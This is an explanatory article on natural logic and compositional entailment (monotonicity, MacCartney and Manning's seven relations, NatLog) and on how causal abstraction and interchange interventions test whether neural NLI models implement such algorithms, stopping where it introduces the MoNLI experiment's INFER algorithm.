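# Natural logic and compositional semantics as candidate algorithms inside neural networks

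## Background: how natural logic computes entailment

Natural logic is a family of calculi for drawing inferences directly from the words and phrases of sentences, without translating them into a formal language. It draws on compositional semantics, the study of how the meanings of words combine into the meanings of phrases and sentences. Logicians and linguists developed these theories to explain human language, and in the 2000s computer scientists built some of them into software. Neural networks later learned from labelled examples to judge fairly well whether one sentence follows from another, without any programmer writing down the steps. Between 2019 and 2021, a group of linguists, logicians and computer scientists treated natural logic as a candidate algorithm, meaning an explicit procedure with named intermediate steps that a network might be carrying out. They tested the match by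 intervening on the networks' internal states.

Knowing how to run the procedure by hand makes those tests much easier to follow, because the researchers looked inside the networks for the procedure's intermediate results.

### The task

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it.

The standard of entailment is informal. A premise entails a hypothesis if a competent speaker would infer the hypothesis from it. *Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009) gives the example of a premise that begins "Several airlines polled saw costs grow more than expected" and the hypothesis "Some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases". An ordinary reader accepts the inference, although an airline could see its costs rise without reporting it.

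Early NLI programs mostly compared words, and answered "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis had a close match in the premise. This works surprisingly often, but it cannot tell "Booth shot Lincoln" from "Lincoln shot Booth", and it goes wrong whenever a "not" or a "no" changes the direction of an inference. Another approach is to translate both sentences into first-order logic and run a theorem prover. This is precise but rarely works on real text. MacCartney reports that one state-of-the-art system of this kind found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems in a standard test set, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong. Natural logic falls between these two approaches. It keeps the sentences as they are and uses only the features of words that matter for inference.

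The theory rests on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase is a function of the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. MacCartney adopts a weaker version of this principle, that some of a phrase's entailments depend in a regular way on the entailments of its parts. If that holds, a program can start from a relation between two words, such as "cat" and "dog", and work outwards to a relation between the sentences that contain them. MacCartney concedes that this approach will miss many entailments, even in sentences whose meaning is arguably fully compositional.

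### Monotonicity

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) illustrates the central idea with two verbs: "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". Everyone who dances moves, so dancers are a subset of movers. Negating both verbs reverses the containment, so people who do not move are a subset of people who do not dance.

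Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, define the idea as a property of functions between ordered sets. Take a set with an ordering ≤ that is reflexive (a ≤ a) and transitive (if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c). For nouns and verbs, a ≤ b means that a is at least as specific as b; for sentences, it means that a entails b. Then:

- a function f is monotone, or upward monotone, if a ≤ b always gives f(a) ≤ f(b);
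- a function f is antitone, or downward monotone, if a ≤ b always gives f(b) ≤ f(a).

The same definitions apply to arithmetic. We can tell which of −(7 + 2⁻³) and −(7 + 2⁻⁴) is larger without computing either number. Since 3 < 4, taking negatives gives −4 < −3. Raising 2 to a power and adding 7 both preserve order, so 7 + 2⁻⁴ < 7 + 2⁻³. The outer minus sign reverses the order again, so −(7 + 2⁻³) is smaller. Monotonicity reasoning in language tracks order in the same way, with words in place of numbers.

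A quantifier such as "every" is a function with two arguments, the noun it attaches to and the rest of the sentence, and entailment can work differently in each. "Every aardvark sees a hyena" entails "Every brave aardvark sees a hyena", so "every" is downward monotone in its first argument, meaning that replacing the noun with a more specific one preserves truth. The sentence also entails "Every aardvark sees a carnivore", so "every" is upward monotone in its second argument. "Some" is upward in both arguments and "no" is downward in both. "Most" is upward in its second argument but neither in its first, since "most humans talk" and "most animals talk" don't entail each other in either direction.

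Each downward monotone operator above a word reverses the direction of entailment, so two of them cancel out. In "Nobody can enter without pants", the word "pants" is in the scope of both "without" and "nobody", which are downward monotone. "Pants" is more specific than "clothes", so "without clothes" entails "without pants". "Can" preserves that direction and "nobody" reverses it, so "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes". If every operator in a sentence is upward or downward monotone, an even number of downward operators above a word preserves the direction of entailment, and an odd number reverses it.

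Reasoning of this sort goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, and the linguist George Lakoff called it "natural logic" in 1970. The modern version dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the logicians Johan van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia turned it into a proof system, the monotonicity calculus. Van Benthem proposed marking each position in a parsed sentence with a plus or a minus, and Sánchez Valencia developed the proposal. Icard and Moss later defined the system precisely and presented a completeness result for it. Icard, Moss and Tune (2017) returned to the subject in *A Monotonicity Calculus and Its Completeness*.

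The monotonicity calculus can express inclusion, as between dancing and moving, but not exclusion, as between cats and dogs. So it cannot license even the simple inference from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle".

### Seven semantic relations

In 2009, MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* closed that gap by defining more relations. To derive them, let x and y be two sets inside a universe U, such as the sets of cats and dogs inside the set of all things. The two sets divide U into four regions: things in both sets, things only in x, things only in y, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. In nine of them, x or y is empty or covers all of U. MacCartney and Manning set these nine aside because people seldom use words that apply to nothing or to everything, which leaves seven patterns.

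| Semantic relation | Definition | Empty regions | Example (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | only x; only y | couch, sofa |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | only x | crow, bird |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | only y | European, French |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | both; neither | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | both | cat, dog |
| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | neither | animal, nonhuman |
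| Independence | all other cases | none | hungry, hippo |

Alternation and negation both relate words that exclude each other, but in negation one of the two words must apply. Most antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", belong under alternation because something can be neither. Few natural pairs of words stand in the cover relation, but the calculus needs it because negating both words of an alternation pair produces a cover pair. Independence is the least informative relation.

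The definitions apply to sets, and MacCartney and Manning extend them to every kind of expression. A common noun or a verb stands for the set of things it applies to, a name for a set with one member, and a sentence for the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sentences are therefore in alternation if no situation makes both true and some situation makes both false. Because every expression stands for a set, the same calculation works at every level from words to whole sentences.

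At the sentence level, the seven relations reduce to the three NLI labels. Equivalence and forward entailment count as entailment, negation and alternation count as contradiction, and reverse entailment, cover and independence count as neutral.

### Projectivity signatures

Monotonicity describes how an operator affects inclusion. MacCartney and Manning generalise it to all seven relations. The projectivity signature of an operator f is a table that gives the relation between f(x) and f(y) for each relation that can hold between x and y. An operator with two arguments has a separate signature for each argument.

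| Relation between the arguments | "not" | "some" (either argument) | "no" (either argument) | "every" (first argument) | "every" (second argument) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | equivalence | equivalence | equivalence | equivalence | equivalence |
| Forward entailment | reverse | forward | reverse | reverse | forward |
| Reverse entailment | forward | reverse | forward | forward | reverse |
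| Negation | negation | cover | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| Alternation | cover | independence | independence | independence | alternation |
| Cover | alternation | cover | alternation | alternation | independence |
| Independence | independence | independence | independence | independence | independence |

The rows for forward and reverse entailment restate the monotonicity facts. The rows for exclusion are new, and a few are worth checking by hand.

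Under "not", alternation becomes cover. If nobody is both French and German, then everyone is either not French or not German, and some people, such as Spaniards, are neither. "Not French" and "not German" therefore meet the definition of cover, because they overlap and together include everyone.

"Some" and "every" treat alternation differently in their second argument. Being early and being late exclude each other. "Everyone was early" and "everyone was late" still exclude each other, but "someone was early" and "someone was late" can both be true. Icard and Moss trace the difference to an algebraic property, distributivity over "and" in this position, which "every" has and "some" lacks. For example, "Every animal is a child and a grandchild" means the same as "Every animal is a child and every animal is a grandchild". So if everyone were early and everyone were late, everyone would be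 both, which is impossible. With "some", the two sentences don't imply that anyone was both early and late, so they don't contradict each other.

"No" is the negation of "some", so its column can be derived by taking each result for "some" and applying the column for "not". For example, "some" turns negation into cover, and "not" turns cover into alternation, so "no" turns negation into alternation.

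Several entries for negation, alternation and cover depend on the other argument being neither empty nor universal. If there are no unicorns, "every unicorn is white" and "every unicorn is black" are both true in standard logic, so alternation does not hold between them.

### Joining relations

The last ingredient is a rule for chaining. If x stands in relation R to y, and y stands in relation S to z, what can we conclude about x and z? MacCartney and Manning call the answer the join of R and S:

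R ⋈ S = {(x, z) : for some y, (x, y) is in R and (y, z) is in S}

Joining with equivalence changes nothing. The examples below need only a handful of other entries from the full table of 49.

| x to y | y to z | x to z | Example (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment | crow, bird, animal |
| Alternation | negation | forward entailment | fish, human, nonhuman |
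| Negation | forward entailment | cover | nonhuman, human, animal |
| Alternation | alternation | undetermined | rose, orchid, daisy |
| Cover | cover | undetermined | nonhuman, animal, non-cat |

What follows relies heavily on the join of alternation and negation, which yields strict inclusion. For example, fish and humans do not overlap, and nonhumans are everything outside the set of humans, so all fish are nonhumans. The inclusion is strict because fish and humans together do not exhaust the universe, so some nonhumans are not fish.

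The "undetermined" rows show where the method starts to lose information. Knowing that x and z both exclude y narrows the relation between x and z only to five of the seven possibilities. For example, "rose" and "daisy" both exclude "orchid" and also exclude each other. But "gasoline" and "petrol" both exclude "water" and mean the same thing, while "dog" and "terrier" both exclude "cat" and "dog" contains "terrier".

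### From "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle"

MacCartney and Manning combine these parts in a three-step procedure. The first step is to find a sequence of small edits (substitutions, insertions and deletions) that turns the premise into the hypothesis. The second is to work out, for each edit, the relation that the changed words generate on their own, then project it through every operator above them in the sentence's structure. The third is to join the projected relations in order.

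A substitution generates the relation between the old word and the new one. Deleting an ordinary modifier generates forward entailment, since a red car is a car, and inserting one generates reverse entailment. Inserting or deleting "not" generates negation.

Three edits lead from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle".

| Edit | Sentence after the edit | Relation from the words alone | Relation after projection | Running join with the premise |
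|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "cat" with "dog" | Stimpy is a dog | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| Insert "not" | Stimpy is not a dog | negation | negation | forward entailment |
| Replace "dog" with "poodle" | Stimpy is not a poodle | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |

The first edit replaces "cat" with "dog". These words are in alternation, and no operator above them changes that, so "Stimpy is a cat" and "Stimpy is a dog" are also in alternation. The second edit negates the sentence, and alternation joined with negation gives forward entailment, as in the fish example. The premise therefore entails "Stimpy is not a dog". The third edit replaces "dog" with the more specific "poodle". This is reverse entailment, but the words are now under "not", whose signature flips it to forward entailment. Joining the two forward entailments gives forward entailment,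 so the premise entails the hypothesis.

The running join appears in neither the input nor the final label, so sentence pairs and their labels give no direct evidence that "alternation" was computed along the way. These intermediate values make the calculus interesting as a theory of a network, because two systems can agree on every label and still compute different intermediate values.

### "Every animal" against "some dog"

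An alternative to editing one word at a time is to treat the premise and hypothesis as a single structure, as Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) do in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They line up each word of one sentence with its counterpart in the other, compute a relation for each pair, and combine the results up the tree of phrases. The later experiments on sentences with two quantifiers use this method.

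An ordinary projectivity signature describes a single operator, so it doesn't suffice when aligned operators differ. Geiger and colleagues define a joint projectivity signature for a pair of operators f and g. It maps the relation between x and y to the relation between f(x) and g(y). When f and g are the same operator, it reduces to the ordinary signature.

When a premise contains "every animal" and the hypothesis contains "some dog", the aligned nouns are "animal" and "dog". They stand in reverse entailment, because all dogs are animals but not all animals are dogs. The aligned quantifiers, "every" and "some", select a joint signature, which maps reverse entailment between the nouns to forward entailment between the phrases. This is because any verb phrase that holds of every animal also holds of every dog and, since dogs exist, of some dog. The converse fails, because "barks" holds of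 some dog but not of every animal. Completing both phrases with the same verb preserves the relation, so "every animal breathes" entails "some dog breathes".

Swapping the quantifiers changes the result even though the nouns stay the same. If the premise has "some animal" and the hypothesis has "every dog", the relation between the nouns is still reverse entailment, but the joint signature of "some" and "every" gives reverse entailment between the full sentences.

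The edit method gives the same result for the original pair in two steps. Replacing "animal" with "dog" generates reverse entailment, which "every" turns into forward entailment. Replacing "every" with "some" also generates forward entailment, and the two join to forward entailment. The choice between the methods is a matter of convenience for this pair, but not for all pairs.

### Where the calculus falls short

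"Not all birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly" are equivalent by one of de Morgan's laws for quantifiers, but MacCartney shows that the edit method cannot establish this. Deleting "not" generates negation. Replacing "all" with "some" generates forward entailment, and negation joined with forward entailment gives cover. Inserting "not" after "some birds" generates negation, which "some" projects as cover. Cover joined with cover leaves five possibilities open: equivalence, forward entailment, reverse entailment, cover and independence. The method cannot determine that equivalence is the right one. MacCartney finds that all six orderings of the three edits lead to the same result.

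Joint signatures fix this kind of failure. For "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" (meaning that no dog eats), the edit method yields independence, although exactly one of the two sentences must be true. Geiger and colleagues add an entry to the joint signature of "some" and "every" that maps negation in the second argument directly to negation. They describe this as a small extension of the theory, but it makes the version of natural logic later tested on networks stronger than the one MacCartney and Manning published.

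The de Morgan case is an example of a wider weakness. Of the 49 possible joins, 32 yield a single relation and 17 yield a range of possibilities. Long chains of edits therefore tend to become less informative, and once all seven relations are possible, no further join can rule any out. With relations drawn at random, this takes five joins on average. The order of edits can matter for the same reason. MacCartney works through three ways of turning "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans" into "James Dean didn't dance without pants". Two yield forward entailment. The other inserts "not" inside the scope of "refused", which requires joining alternation with alternation and eventually leaves all seven relations possible.

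MacCartney does not prove that the method never gives a false answer, as opposed to an uninformative one, and describes an imaginary adverb that would make it do so. Suppose "X-ly" added nothing to the meaning of a sentence but was downward monotone. Starting from "John runs X-ly", deleting the adverb and then replacing "runs" with "moves" gives forward entailment to "John moves". Replacing the verb first, while the adverb is still there to reverse the relation, gives reverse entailment. The two answers cannot both be right. MacCartney knows of no real word that behaves like this and conjectures that no language has one, which seems plausible but is unproven.

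Djalali (2014), in *Synthetic logic*, studies the join table by itself, leaving out independence and the undetermined entries and adding some elementary rules, such as the symmetry of equivalence. Djalali proves that the resulting calculus derives exactly the relations that follow from a given set of relations between words. The informative joins are therefore sound, and the doubt about soundness concerns the earlier steps of choosing the edits, assigning relations to words that may be vague or ambiguous, and determining each operator's scope.

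The theory does not cover presupposition. "He admitted that he knew" implies "he knew", but not the reverse, so deleting "admitted that" looks like forward entailment. The signature of "not" would then make the relation between "he didn't admit that he knew" and "he didn't know" reverse entailment. But "admit" presupposes the truth of what follows it, and presuppositions, unlike entailments, survive negation, so someone who didn't admit that he knew still knew. The two sentences therefore cannot both be true in normal use, whereas reverse entailment requires that they can. MacCartney and Manning leave the problem for future work.

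The method also has no general way to combine several premises, which rules out many textbook inferences, including modus ponens.

### NatLog

MacCartney and Manning built the calculus into a program called NatLog, which they first described in 2007 and improved in 2008. It parses both sentences and takes a list of edits from an outside source. A decision tree, trained on 2,449 hand-labelled edits, then predicts the relation that each edit generates, using WordNet, a database of synonyms and more general or more specific terms. The program projects each relation through the sentence and looks up the joins in a table. If a join is undetermined, the program uses the independence relation.

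NatLog is cruder than the theory in that it marks each position in a sentence only as upward, downward or neither, instead of using full projectivity signatures. For example, NatLog preserves the alternation relation between two words under "some", while the theory would reduce it to independence.

MacCartney and Manning tested NatLog on FraCaS, a collection of 346 inference problems that semanticists wrote in the 1990s to cover quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis, comparatives and other phenomena. They left out the problems with several premises and a few without a clear answer, which left 183. MacCartney gives these results for the three-way task:

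| System | Accuracy | Precision on "entailment" | Recall on "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "entailment" | 55.7% | 55.7% | 100.0% |
| Word overlap | 57.4% | 59.7% | 87.2% |
| NatLog, 2007 | 59.6% | 68.9% | 60.8% |
| NatLog, 2008 | 70.5% | 89.3% | 65.7% |

When NatLog answered "entailment" it was right nine times out of ten, but it missed about a third of the true entailments, as expected of a method that defaults to "unknown" when a chain of joins fails. Its performance closely matched the theory's coverage. It solved 43 of the 44 quantifier problems but only 24% of those on ellipsis, which natural logic does not cover. These results somewhat overstate the program's ability, because MacCartney and Manning corrected the edit lists by hand and had used FraCaS as a test bed during development. On RTE3, a set of longer and messier problems based largely on news text, NatLog alone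 was 59% accurate on a two-way choice, though adding it to an existing system raised that system's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

Nobody would choose NatLog today for its accuracy. It matters here because MacCartney and Manning designed the calculus to get answers right on English sentences, and made no claim about what goes on inside a learned system. NatLog stores the relation after each edit in a variable that a programmer can print, but a neural network trained on labelled sentence pairs isn't built with such a variable. Geiger and colleagues turned the calculus into a hypothesis about networks in 2020, when they looked for evidence that a trained network had learned to compute the relation between two words and to reverse it under "not".

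## Turning a semantic theory into a test of a network

To test whether a trained network computes the same intermediate values as MacCartney and Manning's calculus, a researcher has to change one value in the calculus, make the matching change inside the network, and compare the outputs. The researcher therefore needs a version of the calculus whose intermediate values can be set by hand.

### Algorithms as causal models

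A causal model has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a function that computes each variable's value from the values of others. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing everything that depends on them. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant, so that variable has the same value whatever the inputs are, and the model uses that value to compute the variables that depend on it.

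Natural logic fits this format easily. For the premise "every animal breathes" and the hypothesis "every dog breathes", the words are the input variables, and one intermediate variable holds the relation between the two nouns, which is reverse entailment. The projectivity signature of "every" turns this into forward entailment, so the output is "entailment". In an ordinary run, the nouns determine the relation between them, but an intervention can set that relation to forward entailment without changing the words. The signature then turns it into reverse entailment, and the output changes to "neutral", as it would if "dog" and "animal" had changed places.

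Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017 Amsterdam Colloquium) works out what it means to treat any program as a causal model. A program starts with some values for its variables and changes them step by step until it halts. An intervention holds some variables at chosen values throughout the run, so any instruction that would overwrite them has no effect. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first can change the second while all other variables are held fixed.

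Icard's paper is about the meaning of conditional sentences and does not discuss neural networks. In one example, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would each like to help if Alf were in trouble, but not if the other is already helping. Each would look once, see nobody on the way, and set off, so if Alf were in trouble, both would go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already going, Cam would stay at home. Both conditionals seem true. Structural equation models, the standard kind of causal model, cannot make both true without adding explicit information about time. If the equations have a solution in which Alf is in trouble and both neighbours go, it remains a solution when we set Bea's going by hand, so Cam still goes. A four-line program makes both conditionals true, because holding "Bea goes" fixed from the start changes what Cam decides. Icard argues that programs therefore have advantages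 for analysing conditionals and causal language, but allows that structural equations may often be more useful for scientific explanation.

The difference does not affect the experiments on natural logic. The variables in the Alf example influence one another in a loop, but the calculus computes each variable once, from variables below it in a tree of phrases. Holding a value fixed during the run therefore gives the same result as solving the equations with that value. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, proved more generally that the two kinds of model are equivalent under suitable restrictions.

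### Three stages and an addition problem

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-stage test. The researcher writes a candidate algorithm as a causal model, searches for an alignment between the model's variables and locations in the network, and checks the alignment with interchange interventions. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) had already used such interventions to study negation. The 2021 paper explains the method using a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9.

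Suppose a network takes in vectors for x, y and z and outputs x + y + z. One way to compute this is to add x and y first, then add z. As a causal model, this algorithm has two intermediate variables, S₁ = x + y and W = z, and the output is S₁ + W. W only copies z, but including it specifies that z reaches the output separately from S₁. The network's outputs alone cannot show whether it uses this algorithm, because a network that adds y and z first gives the same totals.

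The next stage is to align the algorithm with the network. The algorithm's inputs and output correspond to the network's, but S₁ and W must be matched to locations inside the network, L₁ and L₂. The algorithm doesn't specify these locations, so each choice of them is a separate hypothesis. A large network has too many possible choices to test, so researchers search only the places where the information could plausibly be.

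The third stage needs two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

| Run of the algorithm | S₁ | W | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base, with S₁ from the source | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Swapping in the source's partial sum gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then does the same to the network: run it on the source, record the vector at L₁, run it on the base, overwrite L₁ with the recorded vector, and let the rest of the computation finish. If L₁ plays the role of S₁, the network should also output 12. In general, for a base a and a source a′, the test is whether

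C[S₁ ← a′](a) = N[L₁ ← a′](a)

The left side is the algorithm's output on a when S₁ is set to its value on a′. The right side is the network's output on a when L₁ is set to its vector on a′.

Wrong answers can be informative too. An output of 6 would suggest that L₁ has no effect, and 15 would suggest that L₁ carries the whole total. The source run is also useful because nobody knows in advance which vector stands for 9 inside a trained network, and running the network on 4 and 5 produces one.

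A single success is weak evidence that L₁ holds x + y. In this example, the swap would also give 12 if L₁ held y + z, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Using (4, 5, 9) as the source distinguishes the two possibilities, since the result is 12 if L₁ holds x + y and 15 if it holds y + z. The equation therefore has to hold for every base and every source. Three numbers from 0 to 9 make 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs of base and source, few enough for a computer to check them all.

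### Constructive abstraction

If the equation holds for every pair at L₁, and the corresponding equation holds for W at L₂, then the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, as defined by the computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Informally, one can divide the network's variables into groups and assign a group to each variable of the algorithm, so that intervening on a group has the same effect as intervening on its assigned variable. Constructive abstraction is one form of causal abstraction, the relation that holds when interventions on a simple model match corresponding interventions on a more detailed one.

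A variable in an algorithm can correspond to several neurons together, even if none of them means much alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example based on a psychology task, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In their hand-built network, one neuron fires when the first object's value exceeds the second's, and another fires when the second's exceeds the first's. The algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to these two neurons together, and is true when their activations are equal.

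Some neurons may belong to no group. Geiger, Lu and colleagues prove that their addition algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a small network with three hidden units. One unit computes x + y, one carries z, and the third duplicates x + y but has an output weight of zero, so the proof leaves it out. The algorithm can also omit connections. In a fully connected network, L₁ also receives input from z and may correlate with it. But if the test succeeds on every pair, any information about z in L₁ does not affect the output. A simple algorithm can therefore be an abstraction of a very dense network.

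### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks make mistakes, so researchers need a measure of partial success. They commonly use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the candidate algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits the measure to a 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues and defines it relative to a probability distribution over interventions, so the score depends on which bases and sources the experimenters draw. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

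In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues scored partial success by finding the largest set of inputs in which every pair passes in both directions, because the abstraction holds in full on such a set. An average pass rate doesn't guarantee that, but it is much easier to compute and to compare between studies.

A high average can also be misleading, because a location with no effect on the output still passes whenever the swap was not supposed to change the answer. This is rare in the addition task, where base and source have the same partial sum only 6.7% of the time if the numbers are drawn at random. It happens far more often in NLI, which has only three labels. If 70% of the swaps in an experiment left the algorithm's label unchanged, a location with no effect in an otherwise perfect network would score 70%. Geiger, Lu and colleagues guarded against this by counting a set only if at least one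 swap within it changed the algorithm's output. That rules out locations with no effect, but it is a weak requirement for a set with hundreds of members.

### Why a probe cannot do this job

An easier way to look for x + y in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the value from the network's internal representations. If the probe succeeds, the representations contain that information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a tiny network to show why a successful probe is not enough. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units. Its output is a weighted sum of the units, with weights 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects it.

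| Hidden unit | Computes | Value on base (1, 2, 3) | Value on source (4, 5, 6) | Output weight | Output after swapping this unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | i + j | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | i + j + k | 6 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Third | k | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The network adds all three numbers at once in the second hidden unit, and the other two units don't affect its output. But a probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, so anyone relying on probes would conclude that the network computes i + j, keeps k separately, and adds them at the end. The interchange intervention rules this out, because the algorithm predicts 12 and no swap of one or more hidden units produces it.

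The first unit's value is already i + j, so a probe can read the partial sum there without computing it. This rules out the common complaint that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. The information is present, but the network does not use it. Probes can still help narrow a search, since a location that passes the interchange test on every pair must contain the partial sum in some form.

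### Two precursors in language research

Researchers had begun to combine probes with interventions before anyone tested a whole algorithm. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent language model, which reads a sentence one word at a time, makes a verb agree with its subject. This is hard when nouns of the opposite number separate them. Their test set had 41 real sentences and nine nonsense variants of each. Using probes, they found that when the model later chose the wrong verb form, it had often encoded the subject's number poorly when it read the subject.

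So they paused the model just after the subject, used the probe to find a small change to the activations that would move the probe's prediction towards the correct number, made that change, and ran the model on the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the real sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones, removing a third of the errors in the first case and a sixth in the second. This is good evidence that the probe had found something the model uses. But the experimenters had to supply the right answer to choose each change. The experiment identifies one two-valued feature that matters, but doesn't show what the model does with it.

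Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, came closer to the interchange intervention. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. To find which components carry the difference, they kept "nurse" in the input but set a component to the value it takes when the input has "man". In the terms above, "nurse" is the base and "man" is the source.

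Vig and colleagues applied the same idea to attention heads, the components that move information between words, by changing "she" to "he" in the input sentences. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The method locates the bias and measures how much of it passes through each component. They had no candidate algorithm, though, so they had no prediction of what the output should be after each swap, and a large change counted as a finding whatever its exact size. In the addition test, by contrast, a change from 6 to 13 would be a failure because the algorithm predicts a different number.

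Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the two uses as the same kind of intervention and note that it is also called "activation patching" in research on neural networks.

### What a successful test licenses

If L₁ passes on every pair, we know that it holds x + y, that the network uses this value, and what the network would output if the value were different. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this to three conditions that philosophers place on representation: an internal state must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent that thing. A probe tests only the first condition, but the interchange intervention bears on all three, because putting 9 into L₁ when the input begins with 1 and 2 gives the network a false partial sum, and its answer is then wrong by 6, the difference between 9 and the true partial sum.

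A successful test does not show that the candidate algorithm is the only one the network implements. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much freedom the experimenters had in choosing the alignment. Trained networks tend to spread information across many neurons, so the algorithm's variables often don't correspond to separate groups of neurons. For the task with two pairs of objects, researchers found no direct match in a trained network, but found one after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Later work on learned alignments uses the same idea. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementation in two steps, first redescribing the network's variables with some reversible mapping and then looking for a constructive abstraction of the result.

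With a sufficiently complicated mapping, experimenters can find any algorithm in a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every network implements every algorithm for its task under mild conditions. Roughly, the network must get the task right, be large enough to fit the algorithm, and have layers that don't lose information. The 2021 method is much less exposed to this problem because it swaps the vector at a fixed location, so experimenters can adjust only the choice of location.

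Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but keep their liberal definition. An experimenter can use even a contrived mapping to control the network in the algorithm's terms, and they think this is enough for implementation, though not for a good explanation. People who study a network have seen only a sample of its behaviour, and they usually want to know what it will do on other inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child really judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A contrived mapping that fits the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

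Some evidence suggests that simpler mappings do better. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who allowed only linear mappings and found that locating an algorithm's variables in a language model helped predict how the model would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, one task asked whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version gave prices in a different currency. This supports restricting the mapping but does not settle which restriction is right, and some networks seem to store variables in ways that no linear mapping captures. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) bring several definitions of abstraction into one mathematical framework and report that there is still no consensus on which definition suits which situation.

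A network may behave as natural logic predicts on nearly all sentence pairs, but not all. One could then write a second algorithm that copies natural logic but includes the network's exceptions, and it would fit perfectly. Strictly speaking, the network implements the second algorithm and not natural logic. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because simpler descriptions may be better guides to new cases. They also point out that without some preference for simpler algorithms, it is hard to say that a network has made a mistake at an intermediate step, since every exception is correct according to the algorithm that includes it. The preference seems reasonable, but an experimenter can justify it only by testing whether natural logic predicts the network's behaviour on sentences that were not used to find the alignment.

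## One negation: the MoNLI experiment, 2020

Geiger and colleagues asked whether a trained network first works out how two words are related and then reverses that relation under negation, or reaches its labels some other way. They used one pair of words and one "not", which is about the smallest piece of natural logic that still has an intermediate step worth looking for. The results appeared in November 2020 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop series on analysing neural networks for language.

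Earlier work gave some reason to doubt that neural networks learn a general rule for monotonicity. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) found that extra training on one direction of monotonicity tended to make NLI networks better at that direction and worse at the other. A network that had learned the general rule should be able to improve at one direction without getting worse at the other.

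### The dataset

Geiger and colleagues built the Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) dataset from sentences in SNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs for training NLI networks. They picked a sentence at random, chose a noun in it, and looked up broader words (hypernyms) and narrower words (hyponyms) in WordNet. Each replacement had to appear in SNLI's training data and leave the sentence grammatical and coherent. They made the swaps by hand and threw out results that sounded unnatural.

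Each swap gives two examples, because either sentence can serve as the premise. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the second does not entail the first. Half the examples are therefore labeled "entailment" and half "neutral", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Of MoNLI's 2,678 examples, 1,202 are negated pairs, in which the swapped noun is in the scope of "not". The other 1,476 are plain pairs, in which no downward monotone operator applies to the noun. The files Geiger and colleagues released also record the two swapped words and the distance between them in WordNet. Since both the sentences and the replacement words come from SNLI, unfamiliar vocabulary or syntax is unlikely to explain why a network trained on SNLI fails on MoNLI.

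### INFER and its one variable

A very short algorithm, which Geiger and colleagues call INFER, labels every MoNLI example correctly:

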